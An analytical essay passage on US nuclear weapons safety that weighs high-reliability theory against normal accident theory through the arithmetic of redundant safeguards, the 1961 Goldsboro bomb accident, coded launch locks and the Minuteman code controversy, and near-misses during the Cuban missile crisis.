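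Leveson and colleagues further object that the Berkeley group confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce on schedule for years while poisoning its neighbours. Reactors of the Chernobyl design were calculated to run an average of 10,000 years between failures. The Navy could make carrier landings safer by letting only its best pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but its pilots would get less of the training they need for war. Counting successful landings therefore does not establish how safe a carrier is, just as always carrying out orders on time would not establish that a nuclear force is safe.

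The group also chose its cases by their results. Carriers may have overlapping checks and good records, but an organization with a bad record may have the same checks. Researchers would need to compare the two before crediting the checks for the carriers' good records. Roberts accepts that most research on high reliability still starts with organizations that the researchers already think are, or should be, reliable.

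She had once proposed counting an organization as a high-reliability organization if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organization would pass this test, because one can imagine it failing every second. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They also say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, but they give no figure, so this claim is hard to weigh against the Berkeley numbers.

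The label can also mislead people about the rest of an organization. Roberts lists a pipeline explosion at San Bruno among recent failures of reliability. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric, whose power operations the group had studied. She points out that the researchers studied units that did not necessarily represent the larger organizations they belonged to.

### What invited visitors could see

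The researchers needed the Navy's permission to go aboard, called the Navy their "gracious host," and published the 1987 article in a journal of the Naval War College. They still reported the shortened training and the grounding. They learned far more aboard than they could have from official documents, but they saw only what happened while they were there, among people who knew they were being watched.

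Short visits also reveal little about rare events. A carrier made at most about 1,000 engine settings on a busy day, so a ten-day trip might cover 10,000. At a rate of one serious error per million settings, visitors had about a one in a hundred chance of being aboard for one. They could learn a great deal about how crews caught everyday slips, but little about what officers wrote to their superiors after a serious accident. Roberts adds that the researchers knew little about how the organizations had worked in the past. Answering these questions requires records made at the time, which help only if they were written honestly and later released.

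### Sagan's paired predictions

Bourrier credits Sagan with launching the controversy, because he was the first to present the Berkeley work and Perrow's theory as rivals. The Berkeley researchers later disputed his account of their position, but it gave him something to test. In *The Limits of Safety*, he set out what each theory would lead one to expect in a hazardous organization. His comparison covers these six subjects, among others:

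| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Leaders put safety first and make this clear to everyone. | Safety competes with the organization's other goals. |
| Redundancy | Duplicate parts and overlapping checks make the whole more reliable than its parts. | Backups add complexity, make faults harder to see and encourage people to take risks. |
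| Decentralization | People close to a problem can respond to surprises quickly and flexibly. | Complexity requires local decisions and tight coupling requires central ones, so an organization cannot fully satisfy both. |
| Culture | Shared values lead operators to respond in a uniform and appropriate way. | The strict discipline and isolation that this takes in a military organization conflict with democratic values. |
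| Training | Continuous operations, training and simulation keep performance high. | People cannot train for events that nobody has imagined, or that are too dangerous or politically awkward to rehearse. |
| Learning | People learn from accidents and near-misses, and from simulations. | People deny responsibility, report events badly and rewrite history, so they learn little. |

Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. On culture, the two theories address different questions, since strict discipline might prevent accidents and still be unacceptable in a democracy. On decentralization, normal accident theory predicts trouble whether an organization is centralized or decentralized, so almost any failure seems to fit. The predictions about redundancy and learning are more useful because historians can check whether a backup contributed to an accident, and whether a unit repeated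 a mistake after reporting that it had fixed the cause.

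## The always/never dilemma and the arithmetic of safeguards

Whether redundancy makes a nuclear force safer depends on which failure one is worried about. A weapon might explode or a crew might launch it without authorization, or the president might order a launch and nothing would happen. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the demand to avoid both failures the always/never dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and never detonate or launch otherwise.

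Feaver explained the two halves of the demand to a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). If an enemy believed that a surprise attack could leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong reason to attack first in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could lead to a nuclear war. Measures that reduce one risk can increase the other. If a president gives officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons, an enemy's first strike becomes harder to plan, but a confused or disobedient officer becomes more likely to use one. Feaver told the senators that the best balance depends on technology and the international situation.

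Specialists call the measures that serve "always" positive control and those that serve "never" negative control. A 2020 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology says some countries may shift the balance as a crisis unfolds, because they need their forces to work when called on. Sagan thought the two demands could not both be met in full. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes *The Limits of Safety*, where Sagan wrote that the American military had been "asked to do the impossible". He thought it had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected.

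The same problem occurs in civilian agencies. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended earlier work on redundancy in government to cover both type I errors, in which an agency acts when it should not, and type II errors, in which it fails to act when it should. NASA made a type I error when it launched *Challenger*, and would have made a type II error by keeping a sound shuttle on the ground. In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, whose political superiors want it to approve useful drugs quickly but will not forgive it for approving a disastrous one. For a nuclear force, wrongful use is the type I error and failure to carry out a proper order is the type II error.

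### Three safeguards in series and in parallel

A safeguard can be a lock, a rule or a person that either permits or blocks the use of a weapon. Suppose each safeguard lets through one wrongful use in a hundred and blocks one proper use in a hundred. Three such safeguards can work in series, where all three must permit the use, or in parallel, where permission from any one is enough.

In series, a wrongful use succeeds only if all three safeguards fail, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But any one safeguard can block a proper use. The chance that all three permit it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97, so about 3 per cent of proper orders fail. In parallel, about 3 per cent of wrongful uses succeed and one in a million proper orders fails. A third possibility is to require permission from any two of the three.

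| Arrangement | Chance that a wrongful use gets through | Chance that a proper use fails |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three in series | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| Three in parallel | about 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

American nuclear forces use both series and parallel arrangements. The two officers in a missile crew must act together to launch, which is a series arrangement, while the order reaches them in parallel over several kinds of radio, cable and satellite link.

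The table gives chances per attempt, and its 1 per cent error rate is invented to keep the sums simple. The overall risk also depends on how often each kind of attempt occurs. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, whereas crashes, fires and handling mistakes have happened many times. If a thousand mishaps each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be about one in a thousand.

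The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's 0.01 chance of letting a wrongful use through comes from a cause, such as a fire, that would defeat all three. That cause alone has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Independent failures add 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million, so the total is about 1 in 2,000, roughly 500 times the original figure.

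The 5 per cent is also an assumption, and nobody has measured the real share for nuclear weapons, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With a share of 1 per cent, the risk is still about 100 times one in a million, and even a share of 0.01 per cent doubles the one-in-a-million risk. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same fire would destroy leaves the chance of a wrongful use at about 1 in 2,000 and raises the chance that a proper order fails from about 3 to about 4 per cent.

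An officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* says today's Minuteman missiles have "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That is reassuring about individual parts, but a common cause can disable many at once.

These calculations support only part of Sagan's argument. Even with the common cause, three safeguards in series are about 20 times better than one at stopping a wrongful use, so the common cause reduces the benefit of redundancy but does not make it harmful. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan makes the stronger claim that the added devices themselves create new dangers. Only evidence about real devices can support that claim.

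Engineers can also respond by building better safeguards instead of adding more. If each safeguard erred one time in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, three in series would let a wrongful use through once in a billion attempts and block only about 0.3 per cent of proper orders. Both figures improve, so the always/never dilemma is a strict trade-off only when the quality of the safeguards stays the same.

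### The bombs at Goldsboro

Crews kept early nuclear bombs safe by storing the nuclear material apart from the explosives and inserting it only when needed. In the late 1950s, the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material built in. Bombers could now carry weapons ready for immediate use, but crews could no longer rely on physical separation for safety.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes records of what officials said about the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to detonate. An officer who briefed President Eisenhower that year said the probability "approaches zero".

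Carl Carlson was less confident. He was a young physicist at Sandia, the government laboratory responsible for the systems that arm and fire nuclear weapons. In a 1959 study, he concluded that forces kept ready for war could not be absolutely safe and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages". He put the chance of a spontaneous detonation, without human error, at one in a hundred million. The Archive does not say whether this was per weapon or per year, so the number is of little use.

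Carlson's study appeared when designers were beginning to accept one-point safety as a requirement. In an implosion bomb, explosives surround the nuclear material and must go off at many points at once to compress it. A one-point-safe weapon produces no nuclear yield if the explosives go off at just one point, as they might in a crash or a fire. Such a design need not slow anyone down, because the crew does nothing differently. But it protects only against an explosion that starts in the wrong way, and at Goldsboro a bomb began its normal firing sequence.

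On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over North Carolina and released two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a later Sandia account of the first bomb. As the aircraft came apart, its twisting bomb bay pulled out a pin that had kept the bomb's generator from working. The crew were supposed to pull that pin with a cord from the cockpit. The bomb then fell much as it would have in an attack, and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches operated as the air pressure rose, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate because the arming switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still at "safe".

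Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memorandum, which the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained while working on his book *Command and Control* (2013). Jones wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two others. The bomb therefore had three useful safeguards in flight, and a single event removed two of them. Arms Control Wonk (2013) describes this less exactly as the failure of three devices out of four.

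That is a common-mode failure. Jones noted that a disintegrating B-52 would probably release its bombs in "a near normal fashion". Several of the mechanisms were meant to distinguish an attack from an accident by detecting a fall through the air, but a bomb that drops out of a broken aircraft also falls through the air. Although multiplying three error rates of 0.01, as in the earlier calculation, gives a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion, the chance was one in a hundred once the aircraft had broken up.

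It is hard to say how reliable the last switch was. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer says that there had been "some 30-some incidents" in which someone or something had operated the same kind of switch by mistake. Nobody gives the number of times that crews handled these switches without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate, but the incidents are enough to rule out treating the switch as perfect.

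The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never came on, and the Archive does not think it was close to detonating. But the impact turned the indicator on its arming switch to "armed", while also damaging the contacts the bomb needed to fire. This is worrying because it shows that a crash could operate the type of switch that had saved the first bomb.

One engineer in the Sandia film says that some people could claim the bomb "worked exactly like designed". That claim has some merit, because the arming switch was a redundant safeguard, and without it there would probably have been a huge nuclear explosion in North Carolina. This gives high-reliability theory some support. On balance, though, Goldsboro supports Sagan, because the designers' safeguards were much less independent than the officials who counted them in 1958 had assumed. Robert McNamara, the secretary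 of defense, was also alarmed. At a 1963 meeting, he said that crashes in North Carolina and Texas had come within "the slightest margin of chance" of a nuclear explosion, and he used them to argue against giving military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

Military readiness and safety both favoured removing the cords that pulled the pins. General Power of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had complained about the cords in 1959 for operational reasons. A programme to remove them was under way when the B-52 crashed, and Sandia's analysts asked the government to speed it up. SAC took longer to learn the lesson about airborne alert, and kept flying armed B-52s for another seven years, until one crashed in Greenland.

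### Numbers for an acceptable risk

After several accidents in the 1960s, officials reconsidered how much risk to accept. By 1968 they had a numerical criterion, according to the National Security Archive, which cites a history of weapons safety that R. N. Brodie wrote at Sandia in 1987. For an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation was to be no greater than one in a million a year. The limit applied both to normal conditions and to "abnormal environments" such as crashes and fires. Spread evenly over ten thousand weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year.

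No test can confirm such a small probability. Engineers have to calculate it from what they know about the parts, and the calculation can be wrong by a factof of hundreds if they overlook a single cause that could make several parts fail together. In the mid-1970s, a review of the stockpile found that for some abnormal environments nobody could predict the probability of a detonation, or even show how unsafe a weapon was. Fire was a particular worry because heat could activate the battery that powered the firing circuits. The weapons might not be independent of one another either. In 1960 and again in 1975, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an accident with one weapon could set off others beside it on a bomber or in storage, which they called the "POPCORN" problem.

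In 1974, Sandia's engineers warned the Pentagon about the danger of fire, showing officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. William Stevens, a Sandia safety official, described in a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022) how officials were furious and how, for some time, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) reports that the Pentagon's Donald Cotter, a former Sandia employee, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

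Sandia National Laboratories later made a documentary about its safety work, *Always/Never*. The title refers to weapons that would always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, mistake or malice. Burr, who admires much of the film, points out that the narrator says only that Cotter found the briefing "sobering". A viewer would not learn that the customer had rejected the warning. The film also leaves out the dispute over locks on the Minuteman missiles.

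Sandia's engineers made weapons safer by developing devices that finish arming them only after they have gone through the physical conditions of a real flight. An intended launch supplies these conditions, so such a sensor can help with "never" while doing little harm to "always". It works better in a missile than it did in a bomb at Goldsboro, because no ordinary accident reproduces a missile's acceleration. Stevens recalled that his colleagues had called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

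Other improvements had military drawbacks, and the military resisted them harder. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, but it is heavier. In the 1980s safety experts wanted it in the W88 warhead for submarine missiles. The Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted in principle Sandia's recommendations on the older weapons, and changes followed, but the four weapons that had worried the engineers most remained a concern. The Strategic Air Command still carried one of them, a short-range missile, on its alert bombers in the late 1980s. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned the missile from those bombers in peacetime. By then a senator had taken up the matter, the laboratories' directors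 had testified, and the *Washington Post* had reported it.

The weapons became safer, which does not fit the prediction that such organizations learn nothing. But engineers inside the system had the evidence in 1974 and could not on their own get the worst risks dealt with, which is close to what Sagan would expect of self-interested groups.

A Minuteman accident in December 1964 seems to fit high-reliability theory better. During a check of a missile's security electronics in South Dakota, repeated removal and replacement of a fuse fired a small rocket, and the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The Air Force was ready to move it without outside advice, but waited after a weapons laboratory official told them to wait for people who knew the design. Engineers then made sure that static electricity could not reach the warhead as a crane lifted it out. The investigators concluded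 that careless recovery could have made things worse, and wanted the laboratories to respond to future accidents "whether requested or not". Deference to expertise worked here, although it depended on experts from outside the Air Force.

### Coded locks

The devices described so far protect mainly against accidents. Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that stop someone from deliberately using a nuclear weapon without authority.

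Late in 1960, the Los Alamos scientist Harold Agnew visited an airbase in West Germany and saw German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear weapons. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The sentry did not know, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. In 1961, Sandia recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon. President Kennedy's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) then gave the programme the highest national priority.

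The military's main objection was that a lock might not open. Because the lock is in series with everything else, it adds another way for a proper order to fail. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a computer scientist's message to a mailing list, reports that the Pentagon worried a great deal about malfunctions in the locks and the procedures around them. But it also explains that parts of the military liked PALs because they made it less risky to place nuclear weapons near the West German border, as commanders wanted. An invading army might capture weapons there, or a desperate junior officer might use them. For many of its shipboard weapons, the Navy instead used a removable component that the local commander kept until he needed it. It rejected this method for submarine missiles because it took too long.

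The best-known dispute concerns the Minuteman missiles. The Strategic Air Command had installed panels on which launch crews set an eight-digit code to enable the missiles before turning their keys. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the missiles in effect had no lock, because the code was 00000000 until 1977 and every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

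In response, Blair (2015) cited an Air Force manual, with changes dated June 1973, which states that "under normal conditions" the switches on the panel "will be set at 00000000". This describes the panel at rest, so it does not prove that the switches stayed at zero during a launch. But Blair adds that the launch checklist had no step for entering another code, and that unlock codes first appear in the manual dated March 1978. He also quotes SAC's own history for 1977, which describes a programme to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre and installing a new panel. From then on, the crew would get the code only as part of a launch order.

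The Air Force's denial is hard to reconcile with that passage. SAC's historians recorded that before the change a crew already had the code it needed, whatever digits were on the panel. Blair says the document sent to Congress omitted the 1977 change.

Two of Blair's other points need qualifying. Bellovin objects that a PAL sits inside the weapon, while the Minuteman panel controlled only the launch of the missile, so Blair was wrong to call it a PAL. Kennedy's order covered weapons assigned to NATO, which is presumably why Blair accused the Air Force of violating its spirit. Neither qualification changes the main point that for about fifteen years a safeguard on hundreds of missiles would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch. The calculation would still count it as one of several safeguards in series.

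SAC fixed this to save money, not because of the danger that Blair feared. It wanted fewer crews, which meant longer hours underground, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed awake. That relaxed the rule that two people must watch each other, and the real code was meant to compensate. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules. The code improved safety and survives in today's system, but SAC gave up part of the gain to operate with fewer crews. Normal accident theory predicts something like this, since people who trust a new backup may take more risks elsewhere.

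Feaver told the senators that rules and people matter more than hardware in nuclear command, and he described a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about or fully understand. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, people at a Minuteman base overrode safety rules to get their missiles ready sooner.

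## Nuclear near-misses during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, and on the 28th the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The American military measures its readiness on a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. During the crisis most forces went to DEFCON 3, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2.

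Two chapters of Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* cover the crisis. In passages that Kelly (2012) reproduces in *Operation Falling Leaves*, Sagan explains that he used the two theories to decide where in the archives to look for clues. He looked for failures, so his cases have the opposite bias to the Berkeley group's. They can show how safeguards failed, but not how often.

The Air Force took more than 13 years to answer a request for SAC's own history of the crisis and another five to deal with the appeal, and it still cut parts of the text, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*.

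### The intruder at Duluth

The Air Force's Air Defense Command flew the fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers. On 22 October, it began sending some of them, carrying nuclear rockets, to outlying airfields to avoid losing them all on the ground. By the 26th, 45 of the 108 fighters available around the Great Lakes were away from their home bases.

The command's historians, McMullen, Volan and colleagues, wrote *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* soon after the operation and said they were too close to it to assess it. But the airfields they describe were clearly not ready. The planners had assumed that the fighters would stay for only a few hours. A county airport in California had a runway, a converted dental van and almost nothing else the Air Force could use. At a base in Arizona, a civilian contractor mistakenly pumped fuel out of an armed fighter instead of into it, spilled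 15 or 20 gallons, and was about to drive off when several men pulled him out of his truck.

Nobody had coordinated Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) plan for dispersing its bombers with the Air Defense Command's plan. Early on 23 October, eight B-47s landed unannounced at Duluth, Minnesota, where the Air Defense Command kept fighters. McMullen and colleagues add that the regional air defence headquarters lacked some of the information about SAC's routes that it needed to let the bombers through safely.

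Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth saw a figure climbing the fence and shot at it. He raised a sabotage alarm, which spread to other bases. Investigators later decided that the intruder was a large animal, "probably a bear". By Sagan's account, the alarm at Volk Field, a Wisconsin airfield hosting some of the dispersed fighters, was miswired, and the crews heard the signal for an enemy attack instead. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed F-106s and started the engines. Sagan writes that the command post learned of the mistake from Duluth and someone drove a car towards the fighters, flashing its lights, to stop them.

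In McMullen and colleagues' account, the klaxon instead sounded at Duluth, where the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal and ordered its alert fighters to take off as a precaution. Their commanders recalled them before they left the ground, and the Air Force then changed the klaxon system at Duluth. The two accounts may describe the same event or separate ones. The 11th squadron had moved some of its fighters to Volk on 23 October, so its pilots could have been at either place.

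In MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, the pilot Dan Barry recalls waiting on the tarmac at Volk that night, which supports Sagan's account. Most other retellings add little. For instance, a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation follows Sagan wherever sources disagree. The false alarm and the order to the fighters are therefore well attested, but the location and the car are less certain.

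This incident fits normal accident theory best. Nobody had designed the system so that an animal on a fence in Minnesota could trigger a squadron's takeoff signal, and it did so through an alarm meant to make the bases safer. Officers caught the error quickly, but they had time only because a fighter needs some minutes to get into the air.

A takeoff would not have started a war by itself, since the pilots would still have needed a target. Sagan told Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that each fighter carried one man, whose "determination and training" were the only barrier to using the weapon. Air defenders only partly knew the routes of the bombers in the air, so one plausible accident was an attack on an American aircraft.

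### Missile tests in the middle of the crisis

Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally test-fired missiles over the Pacific. When the alert began, they put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten intercontinental missiles set aside for tests. The tenth, an Atlas, was already due for a test flight and kept its unarmed nose section. *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) reprints a passage in which Sagan writes that the crew launched the Atlas at 4 a.m. on 26 October without further orders from Washington, and that senior leaders there did not know about the launch.

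No equipment failed in this missile test. The Air Force had approved it before the crisis, and nobody was responsible for asking whether it should still go ahead. This resembles the accidents that Leveson thinks Perrow's theory leaves out, in which every part works as intended. No one intervened, and the missile flew out over the ocean.

Sagan told a conference that Soviet intelligence might have learned about the nine warheads and mistaken the tenth missile for the start of an attack. According to Connor's *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Sagan said that nobody responsible had thought this through. But Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in 1962, so its officers would have had to learn of the launch in some other way and then misread it. The launch is well documented, but its danger is mostly conjecture, which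 makes this the least convincing of the American near-misses.

The Pentagon had been more careful about tests from Florida. In November 1960, pieces of a malfunctioning Thor missile had fallen on Cuba and reportedly killed a cow. When the crisis began, officials remembered the risk and postponed every launch that would cross the island, including a Thor due to fly on 24 October. High-reliability theory predicts this kind of learning from a past mishap. But the officials were thinking about what Cuban and Soviet radar operators might see, and apparently overlooked what American operators might see.

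### The radar at Moorestown

American warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, so nothing could detect a missile from Cuba. In a project called Falling Leaves, the Air Force turned three radars around within days. The first, at Moorestown, New Jersey, began monitoring Cuba on 24 October. The second, a space-tracking radar at Laredo, Texas, was not ready until the 28th. The third, at Thomasville, Alabama, normally tracked aircraft.

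On the afternoon of 26 October, a missile appeared on the Moorestown radar screens. The operators expected at most about five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States. They watched for a few minutes before the track showed it heading southeast, over the Atlantic. It was a Titan II on a test flight from Florida, and no one had told them. An Air Defense Command colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches, and by the next day the test centre had changed its procedure. Sagan counted this in favour of the optimists because the crew had distinguished a friendly missile from a hostile one without a second radar, and the organization had learned from the scare almost at once.

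The new procedure covered only test launches. On 28 October, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator at Moorestown had loaded a test tape that simulated such an attack. Sagan writes that the crew was confused partly because a real satellite came over the horizon while the tape was running. NORAD's officers discovered the mistake when no explosion occurred in Tampa. Later that day, a suspicious track over Georgia also turned out to be a satellite.

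Waiting to see whether a missile explodes is a poor safeguard. It can show that a warning of one missile was false, but if the warning is true, the city has already been destroyed. It also works only if everyone with the power to retaliate is willing to wait, but SAC wanted the warning so that its bombers could leave before the missiles landed.

The backup radars helped less than one might expect from a three-radar system. At Laredo, poorly trained contractors ran the control room, and nobody had a quick and accurate way to test the system. Thomasville was out of action for more than 16 per cent of the emergency, largely because it lacked spare parts and instructions. In its first days, a classified message could take over two hours to arrive, even though the site had a direct telephone line to NORAD. In a comment under Kelly's article, a man who says he was a radar operator at Thomasville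 recalled another launch report that was quickly recognized as false, but nobody seems to have checked his story.

Sagan found at least three false warnings in the radar sites' log books, supplemented by unit histories and interviews, although the official after-action reports mention no serious ones. People wrote the logs as events happened and had little reason to invent alarms, so the logs are among his best evidence. The evidence gives some support to each theory. Perrow would expect a test tape to get mixed up with real warning data in a system that engineers had assembled in a few days. The Titan episode was a success for the operators, which supports high-reliability theory.

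### The Minutemen at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was just bringing the first Minuteman missiles into service. Sagan found that officers there hurried them onto alert without the usual checks and got around the rules that kept a crew from launching without authorization from Washington. In Connor's report of the conference, Sagan says the officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them immediately.

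This was a dangerous condition that lasted for days rather than a chain of events. The crews' discipline was the remaining safeguard. It held, and nobody is known to have tried to launch, but governments use the coded controls and rules described earlier because they do not want to depend on discipline alone.

This evidence is harder to judge than the evidence about the radars. It consists largely of Air Force papers, and Sagan says someone altered the evidence during the investigation after the crisis. If he is right, the surviving documents probably make the officers look better than they should. But in that case his account rests partly on inferring what the alterations were meant to hide.

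Malmstrom does not fit Perrow's theory well, because the officers acted deliberately. It fits Sagan's addition to the theory better, since they had to work quickly and safety rules hindered them. It is also a problem for high-reliability theory. Like the carrier crews, the Malmstrom officers solved a problem on the spot, but their solution made the missiles readier to launch and less safe.

During the crisis, the 28th Air Division, which ran air defence in part of the western United States, objected to an order that conflicted with the Air Force's safety regulations. The regulations allowed a fighter pilot carrying a nuclear weapon between bases to drop it in an emergency if landing with it was riskier, but air defence headquarters had ordered a configuration that made this impossible. The division told its units to stop the flights until it had an answer. According to McMullen and colleagues,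 its superiors replied that the order stood, and the division complied.

### The U-2 over Soviet territory

The United States and the Soviet Union were both still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere during the crisis. The United States sent U-2 spy planes to the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from the Soviet tests. Captain Charles Maultsby left Alaska on one of these flights at midnight on 27 October (4 a.m. in Washington) and was due back eight hours later.

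The National Security Archive (2008) has published documents, collected by the journalist Michael Dobbs for his book *One Minute to Midnight*, that allow a fairly exact reconstruction of Maultsby's flight. On the way to the Pole, the northern lights dazzled him, and he had trouble fixing his position by the stars. At about noon Washington time, when he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, opposite Alaska. Soviet MiG fighters took off at 11.56 to intercept him, and others from a second base tried to reach him at 12.29, but they could not shoot him down.

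American officers could follow both Maultsby and the MiGs by listening to Soviet air defence traffic, but they did not tell him because their ability to eavesdrop was secret. The crew of a rescue aircraft saw the sun rising and asked whether he could see it. He could not, which meant he was far to the west, according to The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole*. Navigators told him to turn left until Orion's Belt was off his right wingtip, which would point him back towards Alaska. He had also picked up a radio station playing balalaika music, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*.

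Meanwhile, two F-102 fighters left Galena in western Alaska to guide Maultsby home and intercept the MiGs. Earlier that week, when the squadron went to DEFCON 3, ground crews had replaced its conventional missiles with nuclear ones. If the American and Soviet fighters had met, the American pilots could have used nuclear weapons to defend the unarmed U-2. The two sides did not fight. Maultsby ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace, glided for nearly an hour and landed at Kotzebue at 2.25 p.m.

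His superiors were slow to understand any of this. His commander, busy with the loss of another U-2 over Cuba that day, did not know that Maultsby had gone to the Pole until SAC headquarters telephoned to ask what his plane was doing over Russia. Defense Secretary McNamara learned at 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after the plane crossed the border, and told the president four minutes later. *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, the Archive's later page on that day, quotes Kennedy's comment that there was "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". The next day, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

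The times and route of Maultsby's flight are reliable because they come from charts and memoranda written that day. Later memories are less reliable. General David Burchinal recalled in 1975 that McNamara had shouted that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not exist until after the crisis. The Air Force had still not published its own inquiry in 2008, so we know less about why nobody had cancelled the flight than about its route.

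I find this the hardest case to assign to one theory.

The northern lights, the swap of missiles and the secrecy about eavesdropping were unrelated until one pilot got lost, which is what Perrow means by interactive complexity. People got him home by improvising with a sunrise and a constellation, as the Berkeley researchers might have hoped. Their skill saved the plane but did nothing about the nuclear missiles on the fighters. Carrier crews improvised within a routine they had practised thousands of times, whereas people in October 1962 were improvising within arrangements that others had improvised a few days earlier.

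### The submarine B-59

Sagan's book came out before the public knew about the most famous near-miss of the crisis. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft tracked one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. It surfaced that evening with its batteries exhausted. According to the National Security Archive, the crew had also endured extreme heat and equipment breakdowns.

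The fullest version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. In a 2012 interview with the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya, he said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, saw searchlights and gunfire, and thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

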